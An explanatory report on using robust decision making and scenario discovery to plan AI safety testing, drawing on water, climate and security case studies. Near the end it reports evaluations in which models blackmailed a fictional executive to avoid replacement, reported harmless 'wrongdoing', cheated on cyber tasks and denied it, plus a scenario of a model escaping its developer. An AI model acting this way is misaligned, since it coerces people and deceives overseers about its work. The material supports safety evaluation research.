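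Lempert, who helped develop RDM, takes nearly the opposite view to SaferAI. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), he warns that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Touzet and colleagues warn against trusting numbers just because they look precise, and decision scaling does end with a probability. The two sides disagree mainly about how many probabilities a decision needs and when to estimate them.

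Probabilities brought in at this late stage can help decide a trade-off like the one about extra testing. Suppose the team considers 4 more units of testing as bad as 5 units of harm. In the severe future, where both weights are 80, the extra testing reduces the remaining harm from 40 to 20. If it made no difference in milder futures, it would be worth doing once the severe future was more than 25 per cent likely. An estimate of 35 to 70 per cent would be a poor forecast, but it would settle this decision because the whole range is above 25 per cent.

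Some people who build quantified models have reached a similar conclusion. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, argues that agreement between models may matter more than accuracy. Two models could give very different figures for annual damage and still rank three precautions in the same order. The paper adds that rough estimates may be enough for choosing among precautions, but setting a limit on acceptable risk may require cautious upper estimates.

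Agreement among models is weaker evidence if they share a mistake. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current models treat their factors as independent, even though an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

Part of SaferAI's objection still holds. Decision scaling can help a team choose between two plans, but a regulator may need to know whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which depends on its size. The method also becomes harder to use as the list of threats grows. With two worlds, the experts argue about one probability, but with ten they have to consider nine, and the break-even point becomes a boundary that depends on all of them. A quantified model may then be the only practical way to keep track, even if the team uses it only to find out which side of the boundary the probabilities fall on.

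### When estimates fall on both sides

Decision scaling helps least when plausible estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point. Suppose one expert puts the probability of the second world at 10 per cent and another puts it at 40. The first should choose the 6-and-2 plan and the second the even plan.

Averaging the two estimates, much as Murray and colleagues combine their experts' answers, would hide the disagreement. The team can instead keep the set of all probability distributions that it thinks the evidence allows. With two worlds, this set is just a range for p, here from 10 to 40 per cent. Touzet and colleagues also favour showing disagreement this way when the stakes are high. The most detailed kind of analysis they describe gives decision makers a family of risk curves, whose spread can represent the differences between experts.

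Two more plans show what the set adds. One swaps the two amounts in the 6-and-2 plan, and the other puts 5 units into cyberattacks and 3 into agents.

| Plan | First world | Second world | Expected harm at 10% | Expected harm at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-and-2 | 20 | 42.5 | 22.3 | 29 |
| 5-and-3 | 21.2 | 31.8 | 22.3 | 25.5 |
| Even | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2-and-6 | 42.5 | 20 | 40.3 | 33.5 |

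The team can drop the 2-and-6 plan because it does worse than the even plan at every probability in the range. So the experts can rule it out even though they disagree about which plan is best.

The 5-and-3 plan almost removes the disagreement, because it is practically as good as the first expert's favourite and only half a unit worse than the second's. It has the lowest expected harm of these four plans when p is between about 10 and 36 per cent. The experts would probably have made less progress by continuing to argue about p. However, the plan leaves 31.8 units of harm in the second world, which is above the limit of 30.

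If no compromise is good enough, the team needs a rule for choosing a plan using a range of probabilities. One cautious rule picks the plan whose highest expected harm across the range is lowest, which here is the even plan. This rule lies between the two that the team started with. It is the same as minimising expected harm when the range is a single probability, and the same as Wald's rule when the range is 0 to 100 per cent, because the highest expected harm is then the harm in the worst world. With a range of 1 to 5 per cent, Wald's rule would still choose the even plan, to avoid the 6-and-2 plan's harm of 42.5 in the worst world, but the cautious rule would choose the 6-and-2 plan, whose expected harm is at most 21.1.

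The team could also compare the plans by regret, which is how much worse a plan does than the best of the four at the probability in the range where that gap is largest. The regret is about 0.5 units for the 5-and-3 plan, 2.75 for the even plan and 4 for the 6-and-2 plan. By this rule the team would choose the 5-and-3 plan, so even with a set of distributions it still has to choose a rule.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the simpler option of using the upper end of a range to be cautious or the lower end to avoid unnecessary regulation. A regulator can use the upper end for every risk and demand more precautions against each, but a team with 8 units of testing can't do the same. Raising the probability of the second world lowers that of the first, and every unit the team moves to one threat comes from the other.

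The team can run only one test, so it must choose between the pandemic and the ransomware. The set of probabilities for the pandemic runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. Suppose that testing for a threat would prevent all the deaths from it. Skipping the pandemic test then means up to 1,000 expected deaths, and skipping the ransomware test means 200, so under the cautious rule the team tests for the pandemic. It does the same under the regret rule, because the wrong choice adds at most 190 expected deaths if the team tests for the pandemic and 800 if it tests for the ransomware.

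Both results depend almost entirely on the higher estimate. If the sceptical expert said 1 in a billion instead of 1 in a million, neither result would change. Anyone who can get a high enough number into the set of estimates can therefore decide what the team tests, and if the team accepts every number, it is back to planning for the worst case. The team has to ask whether the evidence allows an estimate as high as 1 in 10,000. An event tree would help, because whoever gave that estimate would have to break it into steps and defend each one.

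## How the methods have performed in water, climate and security planning

The testing examples so far have relied almost entirely on invented numbers, which can easily make a method look good. Water agencies and governments have applied these methods to real decisions since the early 2000s, and some of those decisions are old enough for their results to be visible.

### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in seven American states, and to Mexico. In 2010 the states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the river's largest dams, began studying whether the river could meet demand until 2060. The bureau first had RAND evaluate RDM, then adopted it for the study's main analysis.

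The analysts combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for how the dams would operate, to get 23,508 futures. They ran each one through the bureau's planning model, which simulates the river and 12 reservoirs month by month. For the states on the lower river, failure meant Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, dropped below an elevation of 1,000 feet.

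Scenario discovery showed that the existing rules were vulnerable there if the river's flow averaged both less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than 13 million a year during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot covers an acre of land one foot deep.) The climate projections were all at least 2°F warmer than the past, so even a future with slightly more rain could produce these conditions. The study called them "Low Historical Supply" because the river had been that dry before.

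The planners then tested four packages of measures, such as conservation, water recycling and desalination. Each year, a simulated manager checked the reservoirs and the past five years' flow, and started the next measure on the list if they were too low. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 to $7.5 billion a year. RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (2012) lists urban conservation, agricultural conservation and groundwater desalination among the measures that helped consistently. The states went ahead with some measures they were unlikely to regret. Bloom warned in a 2015 follow-up study that if a severe decline in flow was about 30 per cent likely, probably none of the packages would be enough, and the region would need more drastic steps, such as water markets.

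The dry future did occur, with the Colorado River averaging 11.8 million acre-feet a year from 2012 to 2021, its worst ten years on record. In August 2026 the Interior Department (2026) announced that Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the reservoir upstream, had both hit record lows in recent weeks. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) acknowledges that the actions of the past two decades were not robust enough to stop the decline.

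The study described the danger well, but the region did too little about it. It is hard to tell how much difference the study made. Without it, conservation might have started later and the reservoirs might now be even lower, or the drought might have forced the same measures anyway.

The bureau used the same family of methods again to prepare new rules for the years after 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) describes 1,200 futures for each option, combining 400 flow sequences with three starting reservoir levels. The analysts ran PRIM on one flow statistic at a time to make the results easier to follow. They found that under one option, Lake Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet in any ten-year drought with an average flow below 11.9 million acre-feet. The river had just averaged 11.8 million, so people could see the risk without estimating how likely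 such a drought was.

The Colorado River states failed to agree on long-term rules after four years of talks. The government instead adopted a ten-year framework, under which it expects to issue new operating rules every two years. According to WRRC's *Reclamation Releases Colorado River FEIS*, Arizona's water department called some of the framework's limits unacceptable, including cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year for the lower river. The developers of robust decision making (RDM) hope that people with different expectations can still agree on a decision. But much of the Colorado dispute is about who gives up water, and describing the possible futures better doesn't settle that.

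### RDM and info-gap theory on the same climate problem

*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) applied both RDM and info-gap theory to the question of how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions when the climate might change abruptly at an unknown threshold. Sniedovich, the critic of info-gap theory, reviewed a draft in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* and reports that the abrupt change was the collapse of a large Atlantic current system and that the draft compared four strategies over 2,662 combinations of the uncertain values.

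The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. According to the draft, neither gives a strict ranking, and both leave people to weigh the trade-offs.

Hall and colleagues found that RDM and info-gap theory order their steps differently, make different use of imprecise probabilities, and treat gains and losses differently. Info-gap theory has a separate opportuneness function for scoring unexpectedly good outcomes, whereas an RDM analyst who uses regret counts a missed gain in the same way as a loss.

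Sniedovich objects that four strategies and 2,662 futures give only 10,648 results, so a computer could have checked them all instead of searching outwards from an estimate. This seems right for a problem that small, and most models that a testing team could build would be about as small. Sniedovich also complains that the draft did not specify how the strategies were scored, so outsiders couldn't check the results.

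The agreement between the methods is mildly reassuring, but both relied on the same climate model and would have shared its mistakes. Nobody can yet compare either recommendation with what the climate does. Much of the other climate work also only demonstrates the methods, as the early study of carbon taxes and subsidies did. In 2016, Molina-Perez tested seven policies for spreading clean technology across 3,600 futures and found none that was robust in all of them. The study examined how the Green Climate Fund, an international body that pays for such projects, could use RDM, but it doesn't document the fund doing so.

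### Terrorism insurance

Security planning is a closer comparison for the misuse of AI than water planning is, because terrorists and criminals can respond to what defenders do, while droughts can't.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. Congress responded in 2002 with a federal guarantee that covered insurers' losses from very large attacks, provided they offered insurance against attacks of every size. When the guarantee came up for renewal in 2007, Congress wanted to know whether keeping it would cost or save taxpayers money. If it lapsed, more owners would go without insurance, and Congress might well compensate them anyway after a large attack.

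*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND analysts built an economic model of how insurers and property owners would behave, using estimates of attacks from a company that supplies them to insurers. The analysts could not predict how much of the uninsured losses a future Congress would compensate, so they varied the share from 0 to 100 per cent. They then ran the model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors.

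Only two of the 17 factors had much effect on whether the guarantee saved taxpayers money. One was the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice those of September 11. The other was the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay. The guarantee saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of values for both.

The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had reached the opposite conclusion after assuming that Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing, which many people considered unrealistic. Lempert and colleagues report that the two agencies would have reached a different conclusion at almost any other level of compensation. Much of the disagreement that had seemed to be about terrorists was therefore about how much Congress would pay.

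Congress renewed the guarantee. RAND says its analysis contributed significantly to the debate, but insurers and property owners were also pressing for renewal. The analysis is more convincing than the claim about its influence, because anyone can follow why the official estimates depended on a single doubtful assumption.

RAND treated the likelihood of an attack as an outside input and varied it, as a water study varies rainfall, rather than modeling how terrorists might react to the policy. That was probably acceptable for this decision, since an insurance guarantee does little to change which building a terrorist wants to attack. It would be a poor assumption for deciding which buildings to guard.

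### From named enemies to capabilities

In the 1990s, American planners sized their forces mainly to fight two wars at nearly the same time, usually against Iraq and North Korea. A detailed official scenario for each war fixed assumptions such as the warning time and the help allies would give. Paul K. Davis, a defence analyst at RAND, objected that forces that do well in one version of a war may do badly in another.

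Davis wanted planners to explore a "scenario space" covering many values of those details. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning* (2002), Davis sets out a way of planning for capabilities that would suit a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces planners to choose. One of Davis's favourite problems was how to halt an invading army from the air. A very simple version looks like this:

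distance the army advances = speed × (days before aircraft arrive + vehicles to destroy ÷ vehicles destroyed per day)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacking army moves 50 kilometres a day and stops after losing 1,500 vehicles, and the defenders must halt it within 400 kilometres. If the defenders' aircraft are in place from the start and destroy 300 vehicles a day, the army stops after 250 kilometres. If the aircraft arrive four days late, the army advances 450 kilometres and the defence fails. The defence also fails if the aircraft arrive on time but destroy only 150 vehicles a day. Planners who tested only an official scenario with plenty of warning and effective weapons would miss both failures.

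The Pentagon adopted the approach in its September 2001 defence review, telling planners to pay more attention to how an enemy might fight than to who the enemy would be or where the war would happen. AI companies do something similar when they set thresholds for what a model can do, without first naming the criminals or states that would use it.

The Pentagon's follow-through was disappointing. It created a new process for approving capabilities in 2003, but in 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the process had approved virtually every proposal, leaving the military with more programmes than it could afford. Planners considered a wide range of challenges but rarely chose among the proposals for meeting them, and choosing is the part of the method a testing team needs most.

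### Opponents who respond to the plan

An analyst who tests two plans against the same thousand futures assumes that the choice of plan doesn't affect which future occurs. That is reasonable for rainfall, which doesn't depend on which reservoir a city builds. But an enemy who learns that the defenders depend on a few air bases will attack those bases first, so the defenders' plan affects which future occurs.

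The effect can be large. Suppose criminals can use an AI model either to break into computers or to write messages that trick employees. If nobody tested for either and all the criminals used the same method, break-ins would do 80 units of harm and trickery 40. A team has 8 units of testing to divide between them, and every 2 units again halve the harm. Past records show that 90 per cent of criminals prefer break-ins. (These numbers are invented too.)

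| Units on break-ins and trickery | Harm if all use break-ins | Harm if all use trickery | Harm if they keep their habits | Harm if they all pick the weaker spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 5 | 40 | 8.5 | 40 |
| 6 and 2 | 10 | 20 | 11 | 20 |
| 5 and 3 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A team that trusts the records puts all its effort into break-ins and expects 8.5 units of harm. Once the criminals notice that the model still writes excellent fraudulent messages, the harm rises to 40 units.

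Running more futures doesn't fix this. If an analyst lets the share of criminals who use break-ins vary evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, the 8-and-0 plan exceeds a limit of 30 in only about 29 per cent of futures. But it exceeds the limit every time if the criminals all pick the weaker spot.

American officials ran into the same problem with bioterrorism. In a 2006 assessment, the Department of Homeland Security used experts' probabilities for terrorists' choices, such as which pathogen to use. A National Research Council committee objected in 2008 that terrorists adapt to defences. It advised against basing decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected its faults, and wanted analysts to model attackers as decision-makers.

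One way to do that is to treat the problem as a game in which the defender moves first and the attacker picks the best reply. In the table, this gives the 5-and-3 plan, which leaves the criminals nothing to gain by switching. Wald's rule, which chooses by the worst case, gives the same plan. Planning for the worst case is often too pessimistic when the threat comes from nature, but it is reasonable against an opponent who can see the defences and wants to do as much damage as possible.

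Most criminals want money, though, and many stick with methods they know. A game also requires the analyst to know what the attacker wants and can see, which may be as uncertain as anything else in the model. An RDM analyst can treat the attacker's response as another uncertain factor, for example by varying the share of criminals who switch to the weaker spot while the rest keep their habits. The 8-and-0 plan is then the best of the three if fewer than about 11 per cent switch, and 5-and-3 is best if more than about 35 per cent do. Investigators could study how quickly criminals have changed methods in the past, which seems easier than forecasting the harm directly.

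Defenders can also make themselves unpredictable. In 2007 the police at Los Angeles airport began using a program that randomised their checkpoints, so that an attacker could not predict the next location even after watching for weeks. Randomisation is less useful for testing an AI model before release, because criminals can try the finished product as often as they like and will find a gap whether the testers left it by chance or on purpose.

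Military planners also ask people to play the enemy in war games. A good player may find a move that no modeller listed, which is an advantage over a computer search. But a game that takes several days follows only one path through one future, so war games are more useful for finding threats to add to the model than for comparing plans.

### What the methods cost and how often people use them

The 2026 Colorado analysis shows roughly how much work is involved. The Bureau of Reclamation held six training webinars in 2023 and launched a website where anyone could design and test an operating plan. By November 2025 the site had 791 registered users, who had created 356 plans. From May 2024, the bureau and its partners worked with specialists on 17 subjects, from fish to electricity, to define what counted as failure. Each subject took three to six meetings, or 51 to 102 in all. The draft came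 out in January 2026.

AI testers sometimes get less than a week with an AI model, which is too little time for any of this work. But most of the bureau's effort went into models, training and standards it can reuse. A testing team could build its simulation model between releases and change the inputs when a new system arrives. It would still need someone who can write simulations and run PRIM, and small evaluation companies may not be able to spare one.

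American water planners have adopted the methods most widely. An alliance of ten large utilities has recommended them as best practice, and RAND's *Water Planning For the Uncertain Future* is a guide for the bureau's planners. According to the RiverWare (2026) user group's programme, the final Colorado analysis used the methods, as the draft had.

Elsewhere, people accept the idea of deep uncertainty more readily than they act on it. *Lost in Projection*, a 2026 review of climate risk assessments, found deep uncertainty in 53.8 per cent of general descriptions of uncertainty, but the figure for decisions about climate adaptation was 8.3 per cent, or two assessments. One was Gibraltar's, which based its plans on the territory's vulnerabilities rather than on one expected path for emissions. Planners who acknowledge deep uncertainty but still plan for a single forecast are presumably short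 of time or need to give engineers one number.

### Liking the process and getting better results

Most of the evidence for these methods is about the process. The Bureau of Reclamation believes that its work strengthened relationships between agencies and helped people understand the models, though it admits that these benefits are hard to quantify. It also assumes that many of the website's users learned something valuable, because so many people kept using it. EDF, an American environmental group, called the draft an important step forward. Lempert argues that the methods can repair fractured conversations between experts, decision makers and the public, but the Colorado talks fit that claim poorly.

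There is better evidence that the methods change what people choose. The website shaped one of the options the bureau considered for the river, and volunteers in the fishery experiment picked robust strategies more often when they saw scenarios instead of forecasts.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in southern California, went further and changed its 2005 plan, which had ignored climate change. Lempert and colleagues describe a later study in which RAND tested the plan against 200 possible futures. In 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20 per cent more than the agency's best estimate. These failures came from a combination of at least 10 per cent less rain, less of that rain soaking into the ground, and climate change affecting imported water more than expected.

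RAND then had the simulated agency compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. With the same first steps as before, these reviews alone cut the failures from 120 to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan with some extra recycling and storage, which failed in 25 cases. RAND reports that even customers who doubted climate change supported the plan.

The agency got a plan that is better in the model and probably in practice, since regular checks cost little and leave its options open. But the failures that fell from 120 to 25 were simulated. Learning whether such plans improve real outcomes would require comparing agencies that used RDM with similar ones that didn't, after both had been through a drought. None of these cases includes that comparison, and a fair one would be hard to make because agencies that try RDM probably have more money and better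 staff to begin with.

### What the more successful cases had in common

The water studies used simulation models that people already trusted, or at least understood. The bureau's model was central to planning on the Colorado long before the 2026 analysis, and states that disagreed about almost everything else could use its results as a shared basis for debate. RAND had to build its own model for terrorism insurance, but needed much less from it. The model only had to show which of two options would cost taxpayers less, and the answer was the same over most of the range tested.

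Failure was also easy to recognise when it had a numerical threshold, such as Lake Mead falling below 1,000 feet or a water plan costing 20 per cent more than expected. The specialists on the Colorado needed so many meetings because many of their subjects had no such threshold, and scenario discovery can't start until somebody sets one.

In each case, someone also had a specific decision to make and real options to choose from. The Inland Empire agency had a plan to revise, and Congress had to renew the guarantee or let it lapse. The study of the Green Climate Fund had a good model and clear targets, but nobody had such a decision to make with its results.

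A testing team has a decision to make and can set a limit on acceptable harm, though people will dispute it, but it lacks a trusted model. It could check how testing reduces harm sooner than the rest of the model, because it can record the hours it spends, the problems it finds and whether the fixes still work after release. It has far less evidence about how criminals will respond, and nothing like the century of river records behind the Colorado studies.

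## What has been tried for AI so far

Nobody seems to have published a full, computed RDM study of policy or testing for advanced AI. Some researchers have applied RDM's reasoning to AI policy without building a model. Others put AI systems through many varied situations and record how the systems behave, using the AI system in place of a model.

### A registry of planned responses

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, uses RDM's reasoning to criticise AI companies' safety frameworks. Mengesha thinks the frameworks work well inside one company but poorly when a problem spreads from one kind of threat to another or involves several organisations. For example, a cyberattack might disable the safety controls in a biology laboratory, or an AI model might copy itself out of its developer's control but fail to improve itself, so that nobody could say how dangerous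 it was.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would then compare the plans. To give an invented example using the escaped model, the developer might plan to ask its cloud provider to shut down the machines, while the provider plans to wait for a court order and the regulator plans to wait for the developer's report. The model would then keep running, even though each plan looks reasonable on its own.

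The organisations could file these plans without agreeing on how likely an escape is, and not needing such agreement is also RDM's main attraction. Getting them to file honest plans would be harder. Mengesha suggests tying access to public computing resources and government contracts to the quality of the plans, and making companies post bonds that they lose if they don't act as promised. Companies would probably resist, because a published trigger limits what they can do later and their competitors may not accept one.

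A registry would also help a testing team see which test results organisations' plans depend on. If no plan depends on a test's result, either the test is less urgent than it seems or an organisation needs to write a plan. But people would have to read the scenarios and plans one at a time, so the library would presumably contain far fewer scenarios than the hundreds of futures in an RDM study. The authority could discover that two plans conflict in a listed scenario, but not how much conditions would have to change before they conflicted.

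### How specific a trigger should be

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also recommend plans with observable triggers. They advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date. One trigger they suggest for rethinking a plan is an AI system completing a multiweek software project on its own. Language models drafted most of the report, and the researchers checked it.

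That trigger may be close. At the pace METR measured, the time horizon of the best public models would grow from 27 hours to 80 hours, or two weeks of work, in under six months. An agency that reviews its plans once a year could easily learn too late that the trigger had been reached, and Sarma and colleagues warn that annual reviews may be too slow.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, are warier of detailed rules. They compare AI to other complex systems, in which a small fault can spread through connected networks, and argue that rules meant to cover every contingency are bound to fall short. They want governments to act early and adapt as they learn. They note that the European Union's AI Act allows for revision without specifying what information should prompt it, which they don't necessarily consider a defect.

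The two views are compatible if a trigger determines when people must reconsider a plan but not what they must decide. A testing team could agree to reconsider its plan when agents pass a certain score, and wait until then to decide how to redivide its effort.

### Rating government capabilities against AI crises

The closest work to an RDM study of advanced AI is a pilot by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. It examines which capabilities a government should build for AI crises when nobody can predict which crisis will occur.

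The team chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats, and AI-assisted cyber threats. For each kind, it picked three two-way distinctions and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For cyber threats, the distinctions were whether anyone intends the harm, whether a few actors or many have access to the AI system, and whether the system acts without human approval. This produced 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both numbers). When several scenarios fitted a combination, the team usually chose the more severe one, so the final set over-represents severe scenarios.

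The team then listed 65 capabilities, such as the ability to contain an AI system that is already in use. It had time to rate only 13 of them, each at most twice. For each capability and scenario, raters judged whether it would be needed, whether a government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and how much damage it would do. Finally, the team counted the scenarios in which each capability met a rule:

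| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly, at a cost of only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | is load-bearing in a scenario that threatens human existence |

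Most of the rules ranked the capabilities in nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this result holds up, a government could act before it decides on its attitude to risk.

Some of this agreement comes from the way the rules are written. Four of the five count a capability even if it helps only partly. The decisive-only rule is stricter and gave a different ranking. Mobilising institutions met it in 4 per cent of the 28 scenarios (about 1), and containing AI systems in use met it in 32 per cent (about 9). A government therefore still has to choose between capabilities that help a little in most crises and capabilities that are decisive in a few. Testers face a similar choice between broad and specialised tests.

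The pilot also found that some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so a government with 11 of the 12 might still fail. A ranking that scores each capability separately can't show that they are needed together. Ranking tests separately could have the same flaw if a company needs several results together before it can fix a problem.

Mengesha and colleagues treat their rankings as tentative, with good reason. The ratings are the team's own judgements, whereas in an RDM study a model would calculate how each plan performs. The team gave every scenario equal weight, and it acknowledges that the choice of scenarios then determines how much each kind of threat counts. It cites an American example in which 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

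Still, a testing team could adapt the approach in a few days by replacing capabilities with tests. For each scenario, the team would ask whether a test would reveal the problem and whether anything else would. It could then roughly rank the tests without a simulation, but not work out how many hours to spend on each.

### What a computed study would need

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an April 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues, describes the suitability of RDM for advanced AI as "largely untested". It says the same of cost-benefit analysis, decision trees and methods that score options on several criteria. This assessment concerns choices such as whether to release, delay or restrict an AI system, and the review doesn't consider which tests to run.

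People on online AI safety forums have proposed ways to fill the gap. One proposal would simulate governments, companies and users as separate agents, each with its own goals, and then search for policies that hold up across tens of thousands of futures. Another, from 2026, would build a free model that think tanks could adapt to their own plans. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance, and warned that think tanks sharing one model would tend to make the same mistakes.

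Some published work comes close to applying deep-uncertainty methods to AI. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) simulates a rule for deciding how much authority an organisation should give an AI system. The rule reduced that authority when the system's advice got worse and could restore it when the advice improved. But the study uses a few conditions, such as "degraded" and "reliable", and updates probabilities as evidence arrives. It doesn't search a large set of futures for the conditions in which the rule fails.

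The best precedent that uses a computer model concerns self-driving cars. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) built a simple model of road deaths with and without such cars. Users set the uncertain factors, which the model does not predict. These include how quickly people adopt the cars, how safe the cars are at first, how fast they improve and whether owners can upgrade them. In a companion RAND study, *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Kalra and Groves compared 500 scenarios.

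The study compared allowing autonomous cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the 10 per cent policy saved more lives in the long term under every combination of conditions the researchers explored, and in the short term under nearly all of them. People who disagreed about how fast progress would be could therefore support the same policy. A critic could still ask for futures in which early crashes turn the public against the cars.

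The study had two advantages that a study of AI testing would lack. Governments already record road deaths per mile, and everyone understands that measure. The options also differed in only one number, so the researchers didn't have to guess how a test would lead to a fix or how the fix would reduce deaths.

### Scenario sets and crisis games

Far more people have written AI scenarios than have computed them. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, developed five detailed scenarios. The British government's science office published five scenarios for 2030, including "Take-off" and "Slow Burn". In RAND's "Infinite Potential" exercises, participants play senior American officials in an AI crisis.

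These exercises are good at showing how events might unfold and who would be unsure of their authority. However, Engelberg argues in *The value of scenario discovery in land-use modeling* that exploratory scenarios have led planners to consider several futures but have not identified robust policies. Engelberg tries scenario discovery instead, using automated vehicles as the test case.

The arithmetic supports Engelberg. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 futures, and five stories cover about half a per cent of them. If a plan fails whenever three particular factors occur together, it fails in one future in eight, yet five stories chosen at random would all miss the failure about half the time. Even if one story included it, readers couldn't tell which of the ten factors had caused it. A testing team can get ideas for threats from a scenario set, but it needs many more runs to find out which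 conditions make its plan fail.

### Searching for failures in aircraft and cars

An AI tester can run the AI system itself, which a water planner can't do with the next fifty years. The tester changes the situation, lets the system act and records whether it misbehaves. The tester therefore doesn't need a model of the system, but still needs a model of how its behaviour leads to harm.

Engineers have tested aircraft software in simulators for decades and had to find a way to handle very rare failures. Ziosi and colleagues cite an American aviation limit of a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing safely. An engineer who simulated flights at random would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of meeting that limit.

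Adaptive stress testing looks for the failures instead of waiting for them. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another plane comes too close. An algorithm controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as the other plane's manoeuvres. After each run, it gets a score along these lines:

score = log(probability of the disturbances) + bonus for a near collision − penalty for the distance between the planes if they miss

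The algorithm learns from the scores which disturbances bring the planes closer, and it concentrates on those. The first term steers it towards plausible failures. Suppose one near collision requires a slow pilot (1 in 100) and an unexpected turn (1 in 20), while another requires three separate sensor faults (1 in 1,000 each). The first term is about −7.6 for the pilot and the turn, and −20.7 for the sensor faults, so the algorithm favors the pilot and the turn, and ends up with the most likely failures that it can find.

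Researchers later applied the method to self-driving cars, letting the algorithm control pedestrians at a crossing and errors in the car's sensors. It found collisions, but a collision isn't always the car's fault, since a simulated pedestrian can walk into a car that has no time to stop. Later versions therefore rewarded the algorithm more for crashes in which the car had behaved improperly. Testers of language models need a similar rule, because they learn little from misconduct that they practically told the model to commit.

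The method depends on knowing how likely each disturbance is. Aviation researchers can estimate this from radar records, but nobody has comparable records of the situations that AI agents will meet. A tester could drop the probability term, but the algorithm could then find failures in bizarre situations, as worst-case planning does. Or the tester could limit the search to situations that reviewers consider realistic, which requires only a rough judgement of likelihood.

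### Varying the situation a language model faces

Several groups now run automated behavioural tests of language models. In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of 16 models from several companies. The researchers gave each model the role of email assistant at a fictional firm, along with information showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. They mainly varied whether the firm's goals conflicted with the model's assigned goals and whether the model faced replacement.

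With both factors present, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. Either factor alone could be enough to produce misconduct, and models hardly ever misbehaved when both were absent. Companies have since replaced these models, but the design is still useful because it ties the misconduct to particular features of the situation.

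Anthropic's Petri, a free tool released that October, automates more of the work. One AI model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the tools the tested model can call. Another model scores the conversation. Anthropic tried it on 14 models with 111 starting instructions. Some models tried to report their employer for wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the sea. Because the auditor improvises, it can also find problems that nobody listed, which partly makes up for threats missing from a model of the threats.

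Testers have to decide what counts as misconduct and how to detect it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Testers should therefore record what a model does and not rely on what the model says it did.

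### Applying PRIM to the results

A team could feed such results to PRIM, the algorithm that cuts away successes until it has a short description of the failures. Imagine tests of an agent that works on a company's network, where misconduct means entering a system outside its task. The team varies three features and does 100 runs of each combination. (The numbers are invented.)

| Can the agent finish within the rules? | Do its instructions list the permitted systems? | Is the deadline tight? | Runs with misconduct |
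|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | No | 3 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 5 |
| No | Yes | No | 6 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| No | No | No | 34 |
| No | No | Yes | 42 |

The agent misbehaves in 100 of the 800 runs. PRIM tries removing each possible answer and keeps the cut that leaves the highest share of misconduct:

| Runs that remain | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
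| All runs | 12.5% | 100% |
| Agent can't finish within the rules | 22.5% | 90% |
| Also has no list of permitted systems | 38% | 76% |
| Also has a tight deadline | 42% | 42% |

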